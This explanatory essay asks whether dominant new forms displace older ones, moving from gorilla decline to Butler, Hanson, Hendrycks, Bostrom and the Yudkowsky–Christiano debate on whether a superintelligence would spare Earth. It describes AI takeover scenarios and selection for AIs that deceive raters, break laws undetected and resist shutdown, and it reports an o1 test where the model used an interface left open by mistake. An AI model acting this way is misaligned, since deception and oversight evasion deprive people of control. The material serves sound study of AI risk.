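# Whether dominant new forms displace older ones: competition, selection and coexistence

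## What counts as displacement

Displacement is the loss an older form of life, society or technology suffers because a newer one has risen. Ecologists study it when an introduced species spreads across an island, historians when settlers with better weapons move into a country, and economists when a machine takes over a trade. Since the nineteenth century, writers have also asked whether machines might one day do to humans what humans have done to other animals, and with the growth of artificial intelligence (AI), computer scientists and philosophers have begun to study that question seriously. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly about whether facts they agree on amount to displacement.

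Gorillas are a case of this kind. They still exist, and one population is growing, yet Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, used them as a warning in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). In a passage that the AI researcher Scott Emmons quotes, Russell points out that the gorillas' ancestors accidentally gave rise to the lineage that led to humans, and that gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". He asks whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with machines much more intelligent than they are, and calls this the *gorilla problem*.

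Russell's *If We Succeed* (2022) argues that intelligence gives humans power over the world and over other species, and that humans will build systems more intelligent than themselves. Humans will therefore have to keep power, forever, over entities more powerful than they are. Russell also quotes a 1951 lecture in which Alan Turing said that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage.

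### Extinction, numbers, share and control

A form goes extinct when its last member dies, which has not happened to gorillas. But a form can die out locally well before it dies out everywhere. Chimpanzees, for example, have already vanished from four of the 25 countries in their range (Benin, Burkina Faso, Gambia and Togo), according to *Human-Borne Pathogens*, an article on diseases that people pass to apes.

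A fall in numbers is a lesser loss than disappearance, though it may lead to it. Grauer's gorilla, the largest living primate, lives only in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. *Catastrophic Decline of World's Largest Primate* estimates that its population fell from 16,900 before the civil war to 3,800, a drop of 77% in one generation. During the war, armed groups in mining camps lived on wild meat, including gorillas. A newer German radio report, Deutschlandfunk's *Wieder mehr Berggorillas* (2026), gives a smaller decline of about 60% over twenty years, to fewer than 7,000, which implies a similar starting population.

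The mountain gorilla, a close relative, has instead grown in number. In the Virunga mountains, where Congo, Rwanda and Uganda meet, there were about 250 in 1981. *Extreme Conservation Leads to Recovery of the Virunga Mountain Gorillas* compared two regimes using data from 1967 to 2008. Groups that had only conventional protection, such as law enforcement and projects in nearby villages, shrank by 0.7% a year. Groups used to people, which guards followed every day and vets treated for snare wounds and lung disease, grew by 4.1% a year. Over twenty years, the first rate would shrink a population by about 13% and the second would more than double it. By 2015 and 2016 the Virungas held between 639 and 669 gorillas, and almost all of the growth had come from the groups used to people, according to *Ecological drivers of helminth infection patterns in the Virunga Massif*. The same article notes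 that vegetation may account for some of the differences in growth, and nobody assigned gorillas to the two regimes at random, so guarding and veterinary care may not explain the whole difference.

Counts in 2015 and 2018 put the world's mountain gorilla population at 1,063, and preliminary data from a new census show a further rise, according to Xinhua's *Uganda's mountain gorilla population grows amid conservation efforts* (2026). The Ugandan official whom Xinhua interviewed gave much of the credit to the money tourists pay to see the gorillas. Villages near the forest get a share, and the villagers come to see the animals as a livelihood rather than a threat.

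The mountain gorilla population is recovering, but its control over its fate has hardly changed. Russell defines power, within the standard way of designing AI, as "the ability to achieve one's objectives regardless of the objectives and actions of others". Control over one's fate is this power applied to one's own survival and way of life. Mountain gorillas have very little of it, since they depend on guards, vets and tourists' continued interest in gorillas. Grauer's gorilla has no more control and has had worse luck. A population that has lost control can suffer badly from events that have nothing to do with it, as Grauer's gorilla did when miners and militiamen who had no policy on gorillas hunted it for food during a war.

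A population's share of resources can collapse while its size stays the same. Suppose two populations begin with 100 members each. The older one stays at 100, with a birth for every death, while its rival grows to 9,900. The older population has gone from 50% of the total to 1%, and if every individual eats the same amount, its share of the food eaten has fallen just as far. How much this matters depends on how many individuals the land can feed. If it can feed 20,000, the older population may carry on as before. If it can feed exactly 10,000, the rival can grow further only if the older population shrinks. A collapse in share is therefore sometimes harmless and sometimes followed by a collapse in numbers, and an observer can't tell which from the share alone.

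Humans could lose control without any of the other losses. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) describes people who become "happy slaves" because they find deciding tiring and let a vastly more intelligent AI choose what they eat, whom they vote for, whom they date and what work they do. Russell, drawing on E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909), similarly describes a race of lotus eaters that grows feebler as machines take over the running of civilization. Nobody is attacked in either case. The loss of control would not show up in a census, and it might not show up in a survey of happiness either. Someone who counts only deaths would say that AI had not displaced these people, but Russell would say that it had, because he asks about supremacy and autonomy.

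A fifth possibility is absorption, in which the older form survives as a dependent part of the newer one. The standard example is the mitochondrion, the structure that supplies energy inside animal and plant cells. Mitochondria descend from free-living bacteria. They are extremely numerous but cannot live outside the cell, so it is hard to say whether the bacteria won or lost. For humans and AI, the nearest thing to such a proposal comes from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, quoted in AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*. Altman thinks a "merge" is probably the best case, since two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict. The merge could mean electrodes in the brain or just a close friendship with a chatbot. He hopes for a single team whose members all care for one another, which would be a much more equal relationship than the one between a cell and its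 mitochondria.

### How much the gorilla case proves

Gorillas illustrate loss of control clearly but are weaker evidence about its cause. Joe Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), observes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. AI Impacts makes the same point with elephants and moths, and adds that human dominance may owe less to individual cleverness than to culture, the store of knowledge that people write down and pass on. If so, a machine that was merely cleverer than a person would not automatically have the power over humanity that humanity has over gorillas. But the force of this objection may be limited, because artificial agents could also form groups and build technology, as Carlsmith notes.

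Another objection, from the writer Kevin Kelly, is that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no definite meaning. *Book Review* (2020), on the blog Slate Star Codex, reproduces Russell's answer that chimpanzees probably beat humans at remembering strings of digits, and that this has done them no good. To be dominant, a form has to be better at whatever determines who controls the resources, but not at everything.

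Carlsmith thinks a more important difference is that people design AI systems, or at least train them and choose which ones to keep, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution. The analogy leaves out this advantage.

### Selection, niches and two ways to compete

Arguments about displacement borrow heavily from biology, above all the idea of natural selection, which requires three conditions. Members of a population must differ from one another (variation), offspring must tend to share their parents' differences (inheritance), and some variants must leave more offspring than others because of those differences (differing success). When all three hold, the variants that leave more offspring become more common. The conditions don't require genes or even life, so people have tried to apply them to firms, languages and computer programs.

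Fitness is the rate at which a variant leaves copies of itself in a given environment. It does not measure strength, intelligence or merit, and a change of environment can reverse which variant is fitter. In the example of the two populations, the older one had a fitness of exactly one because each member left one successor per generation. A rival with a fitness of two would double every generation and pass 9,900 in the seventh. A difference in fitness is therefore enough to change the two populations' shares, but reducing the numbers of the less fit one takes something more, usually a shortage.

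A population's niche is the set of resources and conditions it lives on. The limiting resource in a niche is the one that runs short first and so halts growth, such as light for a seedling on a forest floor. Two populations compete when they need the same limiting resource. If their niches barely overlap, one may grow very large with little effect on the other. Ecologists have equations for how much two competitors' niches can overlap before they can no longer coexist.

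Competition takes two forms. In exploitation, one party uses up what the other needs, as when a tall tree takes the light and weakens the smaller trees beneath it without touching them. In interference, one party attacks the other or keeps it away from the resource by force, as when lions drive a leopard off its kill. Humans have harmed gorillas in both ways. Deutschlandfunk lists habitat loss, which is exploitation, and poaching among the causes of the decline in Grauer's gorilla. Poaching is a form of interference, though strictly speaking it is predation when the hunter wants the meat.

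AI would not have to be hostile to displace humans, because taking up the land and energy would be enough. So a machine that never attacked a human would not necessarily be safe to live beside.

### Butler's letter of 1863

The question about machines predates the computer. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, the English writer Samuel Butler got a copy of Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after he moved to New Zealand, and late in 1862 he published an anonymous dialogue about it in *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper. On 13 June 1863 the same paper printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius".

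Butler's tone is mock-solemn, but he makes a real argument. He treats machines as a new kingdom of life, with the lever as its common ancestor, and suggests that usefulness to man has played the part in their development that natural selection plays among plants and animals. Some machines have rudimentary organs, useless parts that show their descent, and watches may one day drive clocks to extinction. Humans do the selecting, which makes the process closer to dog breeding than to life in the wild. Yet Butler concludes that people will go on giving machines more power, and more of the self-regulating ability that "will be to them what intellect has been to the human race", until humans find themselves the inferior race.

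Butler expects humanity to lose control next, but not to die out. Man will become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man", he writes, and will probably be better off tame than he was wild. His reason is that machines need people to build, feed and mend them, and to dispose of their dead. If humanity died out, he says, the machines would fare at least as badly as the people of Britain would if every other animal in the country died and foreign trade stopped. He therefore expects machines to treat people kindly out of self-interest, as he thinks people, on the whole, treat their livestock.

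Butler's comparison with livestock is less reassuring than he suggests. He grants that people eat sheep, but replies that machines cannot eat people and that meat-eating has on balance made animals happier. Even if that is true, a farmer who depends on his flock has a reason to keep enough sheep in good condition, but not to keep every sheep or give them any say in decisions.

Butler wrote that the protection would last only until machines developed reproductive organs of their own. He thought that day was very remote, but noted that machines were already helping to make other machines. Whether AI still needs people in this way now depends on who runs the chip factories and power stations.

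Samuel Butler ends "Darwin among the Machines" by calling for "war to the death" against every machine. He takes the objection that this is impossible as proof that people's servitude to machines has begun. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), he imagined a society that had fought this war and destroyed most of its machines. Russell, who mentions the novel, hopes for a less drastic way to keep dangerous systems out of use.

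Three claims are now in dispute, and Butler's letter contains at least the beginnings of two of them. The first is that selection replaces the weaker form, because the variants that leave more copies take over, whatever anybody intended. The second is that selection matters much less than the goals of a single agent, because a system that gained enough control could decide by itself who survives and on what terms. The third, which opposes both, is that the weaker form can last, perhaps in a worse position, because the stronger one trades with it, depends on it or lives in a different niche.

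## The argument that selection replaces older forms

Butler expected people to hand power to machines one convenience at a time. Later writers keep this idea and give it a mechanism: agents that put more of their resources into spreading come to make up most of the population, even if nobody wants that result. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would then happen to the things people value. He imagines a future in which minds run on computers, copying and editing them is easy, and no authority limits the competition among them.

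In one of Bostrom's scenarios, these minds stop doing most of their own thinking. A mind that needs arithmetic or translation can buy a standard module that does it better, then another for planning. Each purchase makes sense to the buyer, but the resulting economy may be richer and more complex than any before it and yet contain no conscious beings. In his other scenario, the minds stay conscious but have no time for anything except work. Humour, love, music and play take time and energy, which minds that give them up can use to make more copies of themselves. People may have evolved some of these habits to show off their health and intelligence, but a competitor that could prove its abilities with a certificate would not need such displays.

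In both scenarios, the minds that dance become a shrinking share of all minds, even though nobody sets out to abolish music or consciousness and nobody has to die violently. Bostrom draws this conclusion only for unregulated competition. He thinks a single global authority might prevent it, though that remedy has its own dangers.

### How a small advantage compounds

Bostrom's argument relies on compound growth, and the arithmetic is short. Suppose a new variant makes up one part in a million of a population and grows 1% a year faster than the rest. Let r be the ratio of new to old, and s the difference between their growth rates. After t years,

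r(t) = r(0) × e^(st)

The two have equal shares when r reaches 1, which takes ln(1,000,000)/s years, or about 13.8/s. With an advantage of 1% a year that is about 1,380 years, and with 10% it is about 138. (These figures treat growth as continuous. If it compounds once a year, they become 1,388 and 145.)

Most of the visible change comes late. After 690 years, the variant with the 1% advantage is still only about a thousandth of the total, so an observer might reasonably dismiss it. It reaches half in another 690 years, and 99% about 460 years after that.

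The formula doesn't include the older form's own growth rate, so it can't be used on its own to work out the older form's numbers. If the older form grows by 2% a year and the newer by 3%, then by the time their shares are equal the older population is a trillion times its original size. No planet could hold that many, but the older form's numbers are still growing even as its share falls. A cap on the total population would eventually make those numbers fall too. On a planet that can feed exactly 8 billion individuals of both forms combined, the formula gives less than one individual of the older form about 2,280 years after the shares are equal.

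The arithmetic proves that the two forms' shares change. To conclude that the older form goes extinct, one must also assume that both forms depend on the same fully used resource and that the older form's disadvantage stays the same however rare it becomes.

### Settlers who spend everything on expansion

The pressure to spend on growth could be nearly total on an open frontier. The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, models a wave of settlers spreading from star to star. A ship, or "seed", lands at an "oasis", such as a star with usable resources, and grows a colony that later launches its own seeds. An empty oasis belongs to whoever arrives first, because it is hard to see how anyone could enforce property rights against ships travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light. Hanson also assumes that the settlers' values vary or mutate, that each colony is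 free to act on its own values, and that the process has gone on for a very long time.

A colony with R resources left after building its launcher can make N = R/C seeds, where C is the amount of resources each seed requires. If one seed in A survives the journey, the expected number of successors is G = N/A. Hanson looks for the combination of speed, toughness, distance and waiting time that moves the settlers forward fastest while keeping G at 1 or more.

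Suppose each colony at the front left two successors. Some colonies could then launch a little earlier, with fewer resources, and still replace themselves. They would pull ahead, and their descendants would form the new front. This would continue until colonies could not launch any earlier and still replace themselves. At a stable front, therefore, G, the number of successors per colony, is exactly 1, even if each colony launches a million seeds.

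Selection at the front can favor extreme spending on tougher ships. If the risk of destruction is the same for every light-year, doubling a ship's toughness can raise its chance of survival from one in a trillion to one in a million, and doubling it again raises the chance to one in a thousand. A colony at the front would accept a millionfold rise in the cost of each ship for the first of these improvements, because settlers who would rather spend the money on a pleasant life at home have already fallen behind.

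Hanson compares interstellar colonization to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. A rare sapling may also survive in a large, quiet region with few competitors. Settlers in a hurry have no use for resources that yield slowly, and those who fall behind the front want to catch up with it rather than stay and build. This leaves older forms better off than the paper's title suggests. Hanson was trying to explain why astronomers see so many unused stars and no aliens, and he concludes that Earth could be an oasis that a wave of colonization missed. The expanders would then hold the frontier while a slower form of life carried on in a place they had passed over.

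The frontier result depends on all of Hanson's assumptions. He says he has not much considered slower waves of settlers with different preferences, who might live on what the first wave left. *Space races*, a later paper on settling the universe fast, points out that settlers in his model hop short distances, which gives selection many generations to work on. A civilization that sent probes directly across very long distances would pass through only a few generations and use limited resources, though internal competition might still change its strategy.

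Hanson later put more weight on coordination, arguing in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008) that our descendants' "personalities" depend on how strongly they coordinate their behaviour during a crucial era. Genes coordinate within a body and animals within a tribe, but on larger scales living things mostly compete, which is why biologists can use selection to predict so much. If settlers agreed on binding rules before they left home, selection would no longer be a sound basis for predicting their behaviour.

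### Firms, armies and the AIs they copy

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, applies the argument to artificial intelligence in the coming decades. He begins with the three conditions for natural selection. He expects AIs to vary because firms, armies and private users will want different systems for different jobs. He expects inheritance because developers copy and adjust earlier models, and even a model trained from scratch reuses architectures and data that worked before. He expects success to differ because users adopt some systems and drop others, while rival developers imitate the winners.

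His example from software is the web browser. Microsoft used its monopoly to protect Internet Explorer, but more and more websites failed to work in it, and its users left. Microsoft's replacement, Edge, runs on the same underlying technology as its rival Chrome.

Hendrycks also appeals to the Price equation, which describes how the average value of any trait, z, changes from one generation to the next:

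Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w Δz)/w̄

Here w is the number of successors an individual leaves, and a bar marks an average. The first term, the covariance, is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more successors. The second term measures how far successors differ from the individuals they came from. The equation is general enough to cover AIs, as Hendrycks says, but it also covers cases where selection favors a trait and the trait still doesn't spread. For example, if engineers remove an unwanted trait from every new version of a model, the second term can cancel the first.

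Hendrycks answers that the engineers are under competitive pressure as well. Their choices about what to keep will mostly reflect what helps their employer stay ahead, so he sees little point in separating human choice from natural selection here. In his scenario, firms first give AIs routine work and check the results carefully. After months without a serious mistake, they stop checking to save money. They replace detailed instructions with broad ones such as "find new ways to make money", and give the AIs bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. A firm that holds back loses business to the others. Armies face a harsher version of the same choice. In Hendrycks's example, leaders believe that they will certainly lose a war unless they give their AI weapons more autonomy, and they may well do so even though they believe it carries a 10% risk of losing control of the weapons.

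He argues that the systems that do best in this environment will have some unpleasant traits. An agent instructed never to break the law has fewer options than one instructed not to get caught. The second may behave just as well on most days, but it does better on the rare day when it can benefit from breaking the law undetected. Similarly, an AI that people find easy to switch off is less likely to last than one they have built into their daily operations.

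AI generations could also be very short. If the advantage in the earlier calculation is 1% per generation rather than per year, the new variant still needs about 1,380 generations to reach half. That takes more than 34,000 years if a generation lasts 25 years, as in humans, but under 27 years if it lasts a week and about two months if it lasts an hour. Hendrycks imagines AIs that modify themselves hundreds or thousands of times an hour, though most of these modifications would be too small to count as a generation in this calculation.

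As evidence that competition already erodes safety, he traces the field from Deep Blue to AlphaZero to language models. Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, used explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, and language models have abilities that their developers did not plan. This history shows developers giving up transparency for performance, but it does not show AIs becoming selfish, since the developers chose each change to get a more capable system.

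Greater ability also does not guarantee greater fitness. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on Hendrycks's paper, calls it an "unfortunate truth" that AIs "will simply be more fit than humans". Hendrycks supports the comparison mainly with facts about ability. For instance, an AI that thought a million times faster than a person would have the equivalent of 11 days to consider each second of a conversation. But calculators are better than people at arithmetic and have not reduced the number of people. Ability matters for displacement if it gives AIs control over things people need, such as income, land or energy. Selection among AIs could be intense without giving them that control.

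In most of the paper, Hendrycks expects humans to become a "displaced, second-class species" rather than go extinct. Like Russell, he compares their position with that of gorillas.

### Two meanings of "selfish"

Some of Hendrycks's critics accept part of his biological argument. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), the philosopher Maarten Boudry grants that Darwinian selection is a proven way of producing selfish and aggressive creatures, and that it works in computers as well as in living things. The important question is what "selfish" means outside biology.

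Hendrycks uses "selfish" for behaviour that increases the spread of an agent's own information, often at the expense of others. The behaviour need not be intentional. For example, the lancet liver fluke, a parasite, drives an ant up a blade of grass, where a grazing animal can eat them both. In an appendix he goes further and says that a worker bee that dies stinging an intruder is selfish from an information-centred point of view, because it saves relatives that carry the same information. By that standard, an AI that a million firms copy because it is honest and considerate would also count as selfish. Hendrycks lists usefulness first among the traits that could help an AI spread.

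Yet in his introduction he moves from the claim that the most influential AIs will be selfish to the claim that "they will have no motivation to cooperate with humans". The second claim is about motives and does not follow from the definition. The argument is therefore open to a charge of equivocation, because its premise is plausible when "selfish" means good at getting copied, but its frightening conclusion depends on the word meaning caring only about oneself. The compound-growth calculation works the same way whichever meaning is used. If customers renew honest systems slightly more often than dishonest ones, so that the honest systems spread 1% a year faster, their share grows from one in a million to half in the same 1,380 years.

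In a talk, *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs*, Boudry compares AIs to dogs. People bred dogs to be friendly and obedient, and he argues that developers might similarly select AIs for helpfulness and non-aggression, even in a highly competitive race. Friendly dogs leave more descendants because people like them, but their friendliness is still real.

One of Hendrycks's possible answers is that harm does not require a bad motive. He counts an AI as behaving selfishly when it automates a task and puts people out of work, even if it has no concept of a human. That is a fair point about harm, but the argument then rests on the effects of automation, and calling the AI "selfish" adds very little.

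He has a better answer, which is that an AI can look useful without being useful. Developers train AIs partly by rewarding answers that people rate as true or helpful. When the raters are wrong, this rewards the AI that tells them what they expect to hear over the accurate one. Selection could therefore favour flattery and concealment even while humans were still doing all the choosing. How strongly depends on how often customers find out and whether they then switch. This is less of a problem with dogs, because owners can usually tell whether a dog bites.

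An AI can also serve its customer faithfully and still harm other people. A company may be delighted with an AI that finds ways around the law on its behalf, and people have bred guard dogs as well as lapdogs.

Hendrycks argues that once humans have little left to offer, each of the ways in which cooperation evolves would bind AIs to one another rather than to people. Reciprocity, helping those who help in return, works between partners who can benefit each other, and he observes that humans rarely cooperate with ravens. Kin selection favours helping a relative when rb > c, where r is relatedness, b the benefit to the relative and c the cost to the helper. The value of r is about 1 between two copies of the same model and close to 0 between a model and a person. Selection between groups could make things worse for people. Chimpanzees, for example, cooperate within their own troop but treat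 other troops viciously.

This argument is stronger than the one in Hendrycks's introduction, which depends on a double meaning. It depends on a prediction that AIs will come to spread without needing human approval. As long as people decide which systems to copy, a system can spread by being good to people, and it doesn't have to be related to them, just as dogs are not close relatives of humans. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, reject Hendrycks's argument largely because they doubt that AI evolution will escape human direction.

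### Growing first and spending later

A different objection is that agents who spend on good aims, or on anything besides growth, seem bound to end up with a tiny share of total wealth. Suppose two agents start with equal wealth and each earns 10% a year on it. One reinvests everything, while the other gives away a tenth of its income and so grows at 9%. After about 460 years, the generous agent's share has fallen from half to 1%.

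But the generous agent could save everything now and give it away later. One reply to Hanson applies this to his frontier. If one civilization wants to fill the universe with happy lives and its neighbour only wants to spread, the first can still expand at nearly full speed until there is nothing left to reach, and only then use its holdings to create happy lives.

Probes with a purpose beyond spreading need not be much slower than probes that only spread. Any probe able to cross space and build a colony must already carry an AI and a huge amount of information. Instructions for what to do at the end might add a billionth to the storage and, because storage is a small part of the probe, reduce its speed by perhaps a trillionth. By the time the probes that only spread had covered 10 billion light-years, the others would be a hundredth of a light-year behind. These numbers are guesses, but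 even if the gap were a million times larger, it would be 10,000 light-years, which is less than the width of the Milky Way.

Because the universe is expanding, distant galaxies are receding, and probes can reach only those within some billions of light-years. They run out of reachable galaxies before this small penalty has time to matter. In an endless universe without that limit, the faster probes would eventually surround the slower ones and take nearly everything beyond them.

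The strategy requires patience, and the probes must still have their original purpose billions of years later. Animals could not manage this, because mutation would change them on the way. Computers can compare several copies of the same instructions and correct errors, which makes accidental change far rarer. Hendrycks worries about deliberate change. He expects AIs to edit their successors, and he thinks the systems least bound by their original programmers will both improve fastest and drift furthest from what those programmers intended. If he is right, an agent that keeps its purpose may have to forgo some improvements, and the penalty could be much larger than a trillionth. The penalty would stay small if an agent could improve its engines and factories without changing its goals. Nobody has shown which is true of advanced AI.

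Security is another difficulty. An agent that must defend its territory forever against equally strong neighbours may never be free to use its resources for anything else. But if defence is much easier than attack, it can stop worrying about its neighbours.

The strategy is harder to apply on Earth. Competition among firms has no end point comparable to reaching the last galaxy, so a company that postpones its good works until its rivals stop growing may wait indefinitely. In the meantime, it would have to match them by handing decisions to AIs as quickly as they do and accepting the same risk of losing control. Governments could create an end point by agreeing on limits, but the competition would then no longer be unregulated.

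Even where the strategy works, it preserves the agent's aims rather than the agent's kind. The probes are machines that do the exploring, building and defending that people once did. Humans live in the places the probes reach only if the instructions call for them.

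## What happens if one agent controls the resources

Selection has a grip on Hanson's settlers and Hendrycks's firms because they have rivals. A colony that spends on comfort loses the frontier to one that doesn't. But an agent that could stop any rival from arising would have nobody to lose to, however it spent its resources. What became of everyone else would then depend on what that agent wanted, where "wanting" something just means acting to bring it about. (A chess program wants to win in this sense.)

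### Bostrom's singleton

In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), Bostrom calls such an agent a *singleton*, which he defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and it controls the main features of its domain, including taxes and the division of territory. It could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. A moral code might also qualify if its followers favoured one another and could check who complied. Outsiders would then gain by joining, and once everyone had joined, the code could coordinate the world much as a government does.

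A singleton may contain many agents with different goals, as a liberal democracy does, so competition can continue, but the singleton sets its terms. Without a singleton, a variant that grows 1% a year faster than the rest eventually takes over. A singleton could impose a levy that slows the variant's growth by 1% a year, which would hold its share steady for as long as the levy lasted. Bostrom calls this reshaping the fitness function, the rule that determines which variants leave more copies.

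Much of Bostrom's case for a singleton is that it could prevent arms races, which are expensive even when they don't end in war, and the rush for the stars that Hanson describes. It could also keep evolution from producing an outcome that nobody would choose, such as the economy without conscious beings that Bostrom had imagined a year earlier.

The danger is that the singleton turns out to be a bad one. When one state among many ruins its economy, its rivals may overtake it, its people may emigrate, and reformers can point to a better-run neighbour. A singleton has no rivals or neighbours, so none of this could rescue people from a bad one. Bostrom still thinks it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He points out that political units have grown over time from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, nation states and international bodies. This is fairly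 weak evidence, since large empires have also broken up, and no international body can yet tax or overrule the great powers.

### Why an indifferent agent would take what humans use

The case for displacement by a single agent begins with the claim that agents with very different goals would all seek resources. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that even a robot built only to play chess would, without special precautions, try to acquire resources regardless of anyone's safety. Bostrom made a similar argument in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he treats resource acquisition as an *instrumental goal*, something an agent seeks because it helps with its other goals. An agent that wants to prove theorems and one that wants to make paperclips can both do more with extra matter and energy. Humans need matter and energy too, so an agent that doesn't care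 whether humans have them will take them, even if it isn't hostile.

Nate Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, describes how an AI could freeze the Earth without touching anyone on it, by wrapping the Sun in collectors (a *Dyson sphere*). The AI could also burn the biosphere for fuel. Soares recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. If so, the Sun is a much larger source of energy, because the biosphere can be burned only once. According to *On Eating the Sun* (2025), the Sun also holds the vast majority of the mass within four light-years, and an agent needs mass to build computers.

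Soares gives a further motive for killing people, unrelated to energy. People who have built one superintelligence could build another, and killing them may be easier than watching them forever. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written on the long-term future, replies in the comments on the post that several superintelligent guards per person would use little energy compared with people's own bodies.

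Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the president and the co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put the argument to a wide audience in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They start from the claim that losing control of superhuman AI is the "default outcome" of building it, as AI Frontiers' summary of the book (2025) puts it. In an online supplement, *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, they argue that humans could then survive only by staying useful to the AI or because it cared about them, and they expect neither. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?* responds to people who expect the AI to use some other part of the universe. They point out that humans had plenty of space when they moved into chimpanzee habitat, but took that land too because they didn't have to choose between the two.

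A review in Lawfare calls the book's thesis unproven because it depends on three unsettled questions: how hard it is to give an AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals could overthrow humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. The argument about resources can't settle any of these questions because it only describes what an indifferent agent would do after it had taken control.

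The argument that an agent controlling the resources would leave none for others assumes that the agent always has a use for more. Some people stop working once they have a million dollars, and an AI might be content with a modest solar farm. Yudkowsky (2024) replies in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that developers would count such an AI as a failure and build another. They want systems that cure cancer, and he doubts that an easygoing system can do that.

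His example is a security test that OpenAI gave its o1 model in 2024. The model had to break into a piece of software and read a secret text, but the software failed to start. The model scanned the network, found an interface that the testers had left open by mistake, and used it to start a new copy of the software with a command to print the text. The test is good evidence that training on hard problems can produce persistence, but much weaker evidence of limitless appetite, because the task had a definite end.

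Yudkowsky also replies, more technically, that an AI with a hundred goals would want a little more energy if even one of them were open-ended. An AI with only modest goals might still build an ambitious successor, since the successor would achieve those goals too. This shows that the AI could build one, but not that it would. Still, limited goals protect humans only if the AI can achieve them without taking resources humans use, and an AI that would be satisfied with one galaxy might still take the whole Solar System.

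### The price of sparing Earth

Some enthusiasts for rapid AI development reply that the Solar System is big enough for everyone. The price of leaving Earth its sunlight is easy to calculate. By the time sunlight reaches Earth, it has spread over a sphere whose radius, d, is the distance from the Sun. Earth blocks a disc with its own radius, R. The share it intercepts is

πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)²

With R at about 6,400 km and d at about 150 million km, this comes to 4.5 parts in ten billion. An agent that had enclosed the Sun would have to give up that fraction of the Sun's energy to let sunlight reach Earth.

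Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, then worth about $170 billion, for $77. Arnault can easily afford it, but that doesn't mean he will send it.

Keeping humans alive could take much less than this. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need about 800 gigawatts. If the agent could turn energy into food very efficiently, supplying them would take about two parts in a quadrillion of the Sun's output. If the agent took the Sun apart for its mass, it could no longer leave a hole in the collectors for sunlight to reach the Earth, and would have to use lamps instead. Over a billion years, perfectly efficient lamps would use energy equivalent to about three parts in a hundred trillion of the Sun's mass.

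An agent that planned to settle other galaxies would probably worry more about delay. In a comment on Soares's post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano guesses that keeping Earth livable during a very fast industrial expansion would slow it by closer to a month than a year. Suppose the agent's probes could reach everything within 10 billion light-years if they left on time. If they left a month late, they would fall a twelfth of a light-year short, and the volume they reached would shrink by about one part in 40 billion. This calculation ignores the expansion of space but gives the right order of magnitude. Christiano guesses that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing humans.

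Christiano argues that if sparing humanity took only about a trillionth of an AI's resources, the value of those resources would hardly matter, and even a tiny preference for or against human survival would decide whether the AI did it. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year. People spend far more than that on preserving the environment, and would spend more on treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they don't believe in. Christiano expects an AI's preferences to be messy too, and thinks it could come to care slightly about the civilization that made it in many ways. He doesn't think anyone understands AI psychology well enough to be confident that it wouldn't.

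Yudkowsky and Soares agree that sparing Earth would take only a tiny share of an AI's resources, but deny that this gives the AI a reason to do it. As Yudkowsky says, Arnault could spend $77 on a cookie if he wanted to, but whether he does depends almost entirely on whether he wants to. If he spent $77 each on things chosen at random, he would run out of money before buying three billion of them, and there are many more possible things than that. Soares thinks that making an AI care even a tiny bit, and keep caring as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as giving it good goals altogether.

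The comparison with Arnault drew objections from readers of the essay's LessWrong version, *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*. One pointed out that Arnault has given around $100 million to charity, so anyone who expected him to spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. Another noted that humans would only be asking to keep something they already had. They would be more like a founder whose tiny firm earned $77 a year until Arnault forced him to sell it, and who now asks Arnault for $77 a year so as not to starve. Arnault might well agree to that. Humans are also already here, so an AI has to decide what to do about them, whereas it might never consider most of the other things it could buy. These are reasons to expect the AI to consider human survival, though it might still decide against it.

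### Whether a slight concern would be enough

The disagreement is partly about whether having more resources would make an agent more willing to spare Earth. Suppose an agent holds T units of resources, would give up c units by sparing Earth, and values human survival as much as v units. If every extra unit is worth the same to it, it spares Earth when v is greater than c, regardless of T. With the same v and c, an agent that owned a billion galaxies would be no more willing to spare Earth than one that owned a single star.

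Now suppose that extra resources matter less the more the agent has, so that their value to it grows with the logarithm of T. Sparing Earth then costs it

ln T − ln(T − c) ≈ c / T

This shrinks as the agent gets richer, and eventually even a very small v exceeds it. The size of the universe therefore helps humans only if the agent's preferences are roughly of this second kind, or if it gives each of its concerns a percentage of its resources.

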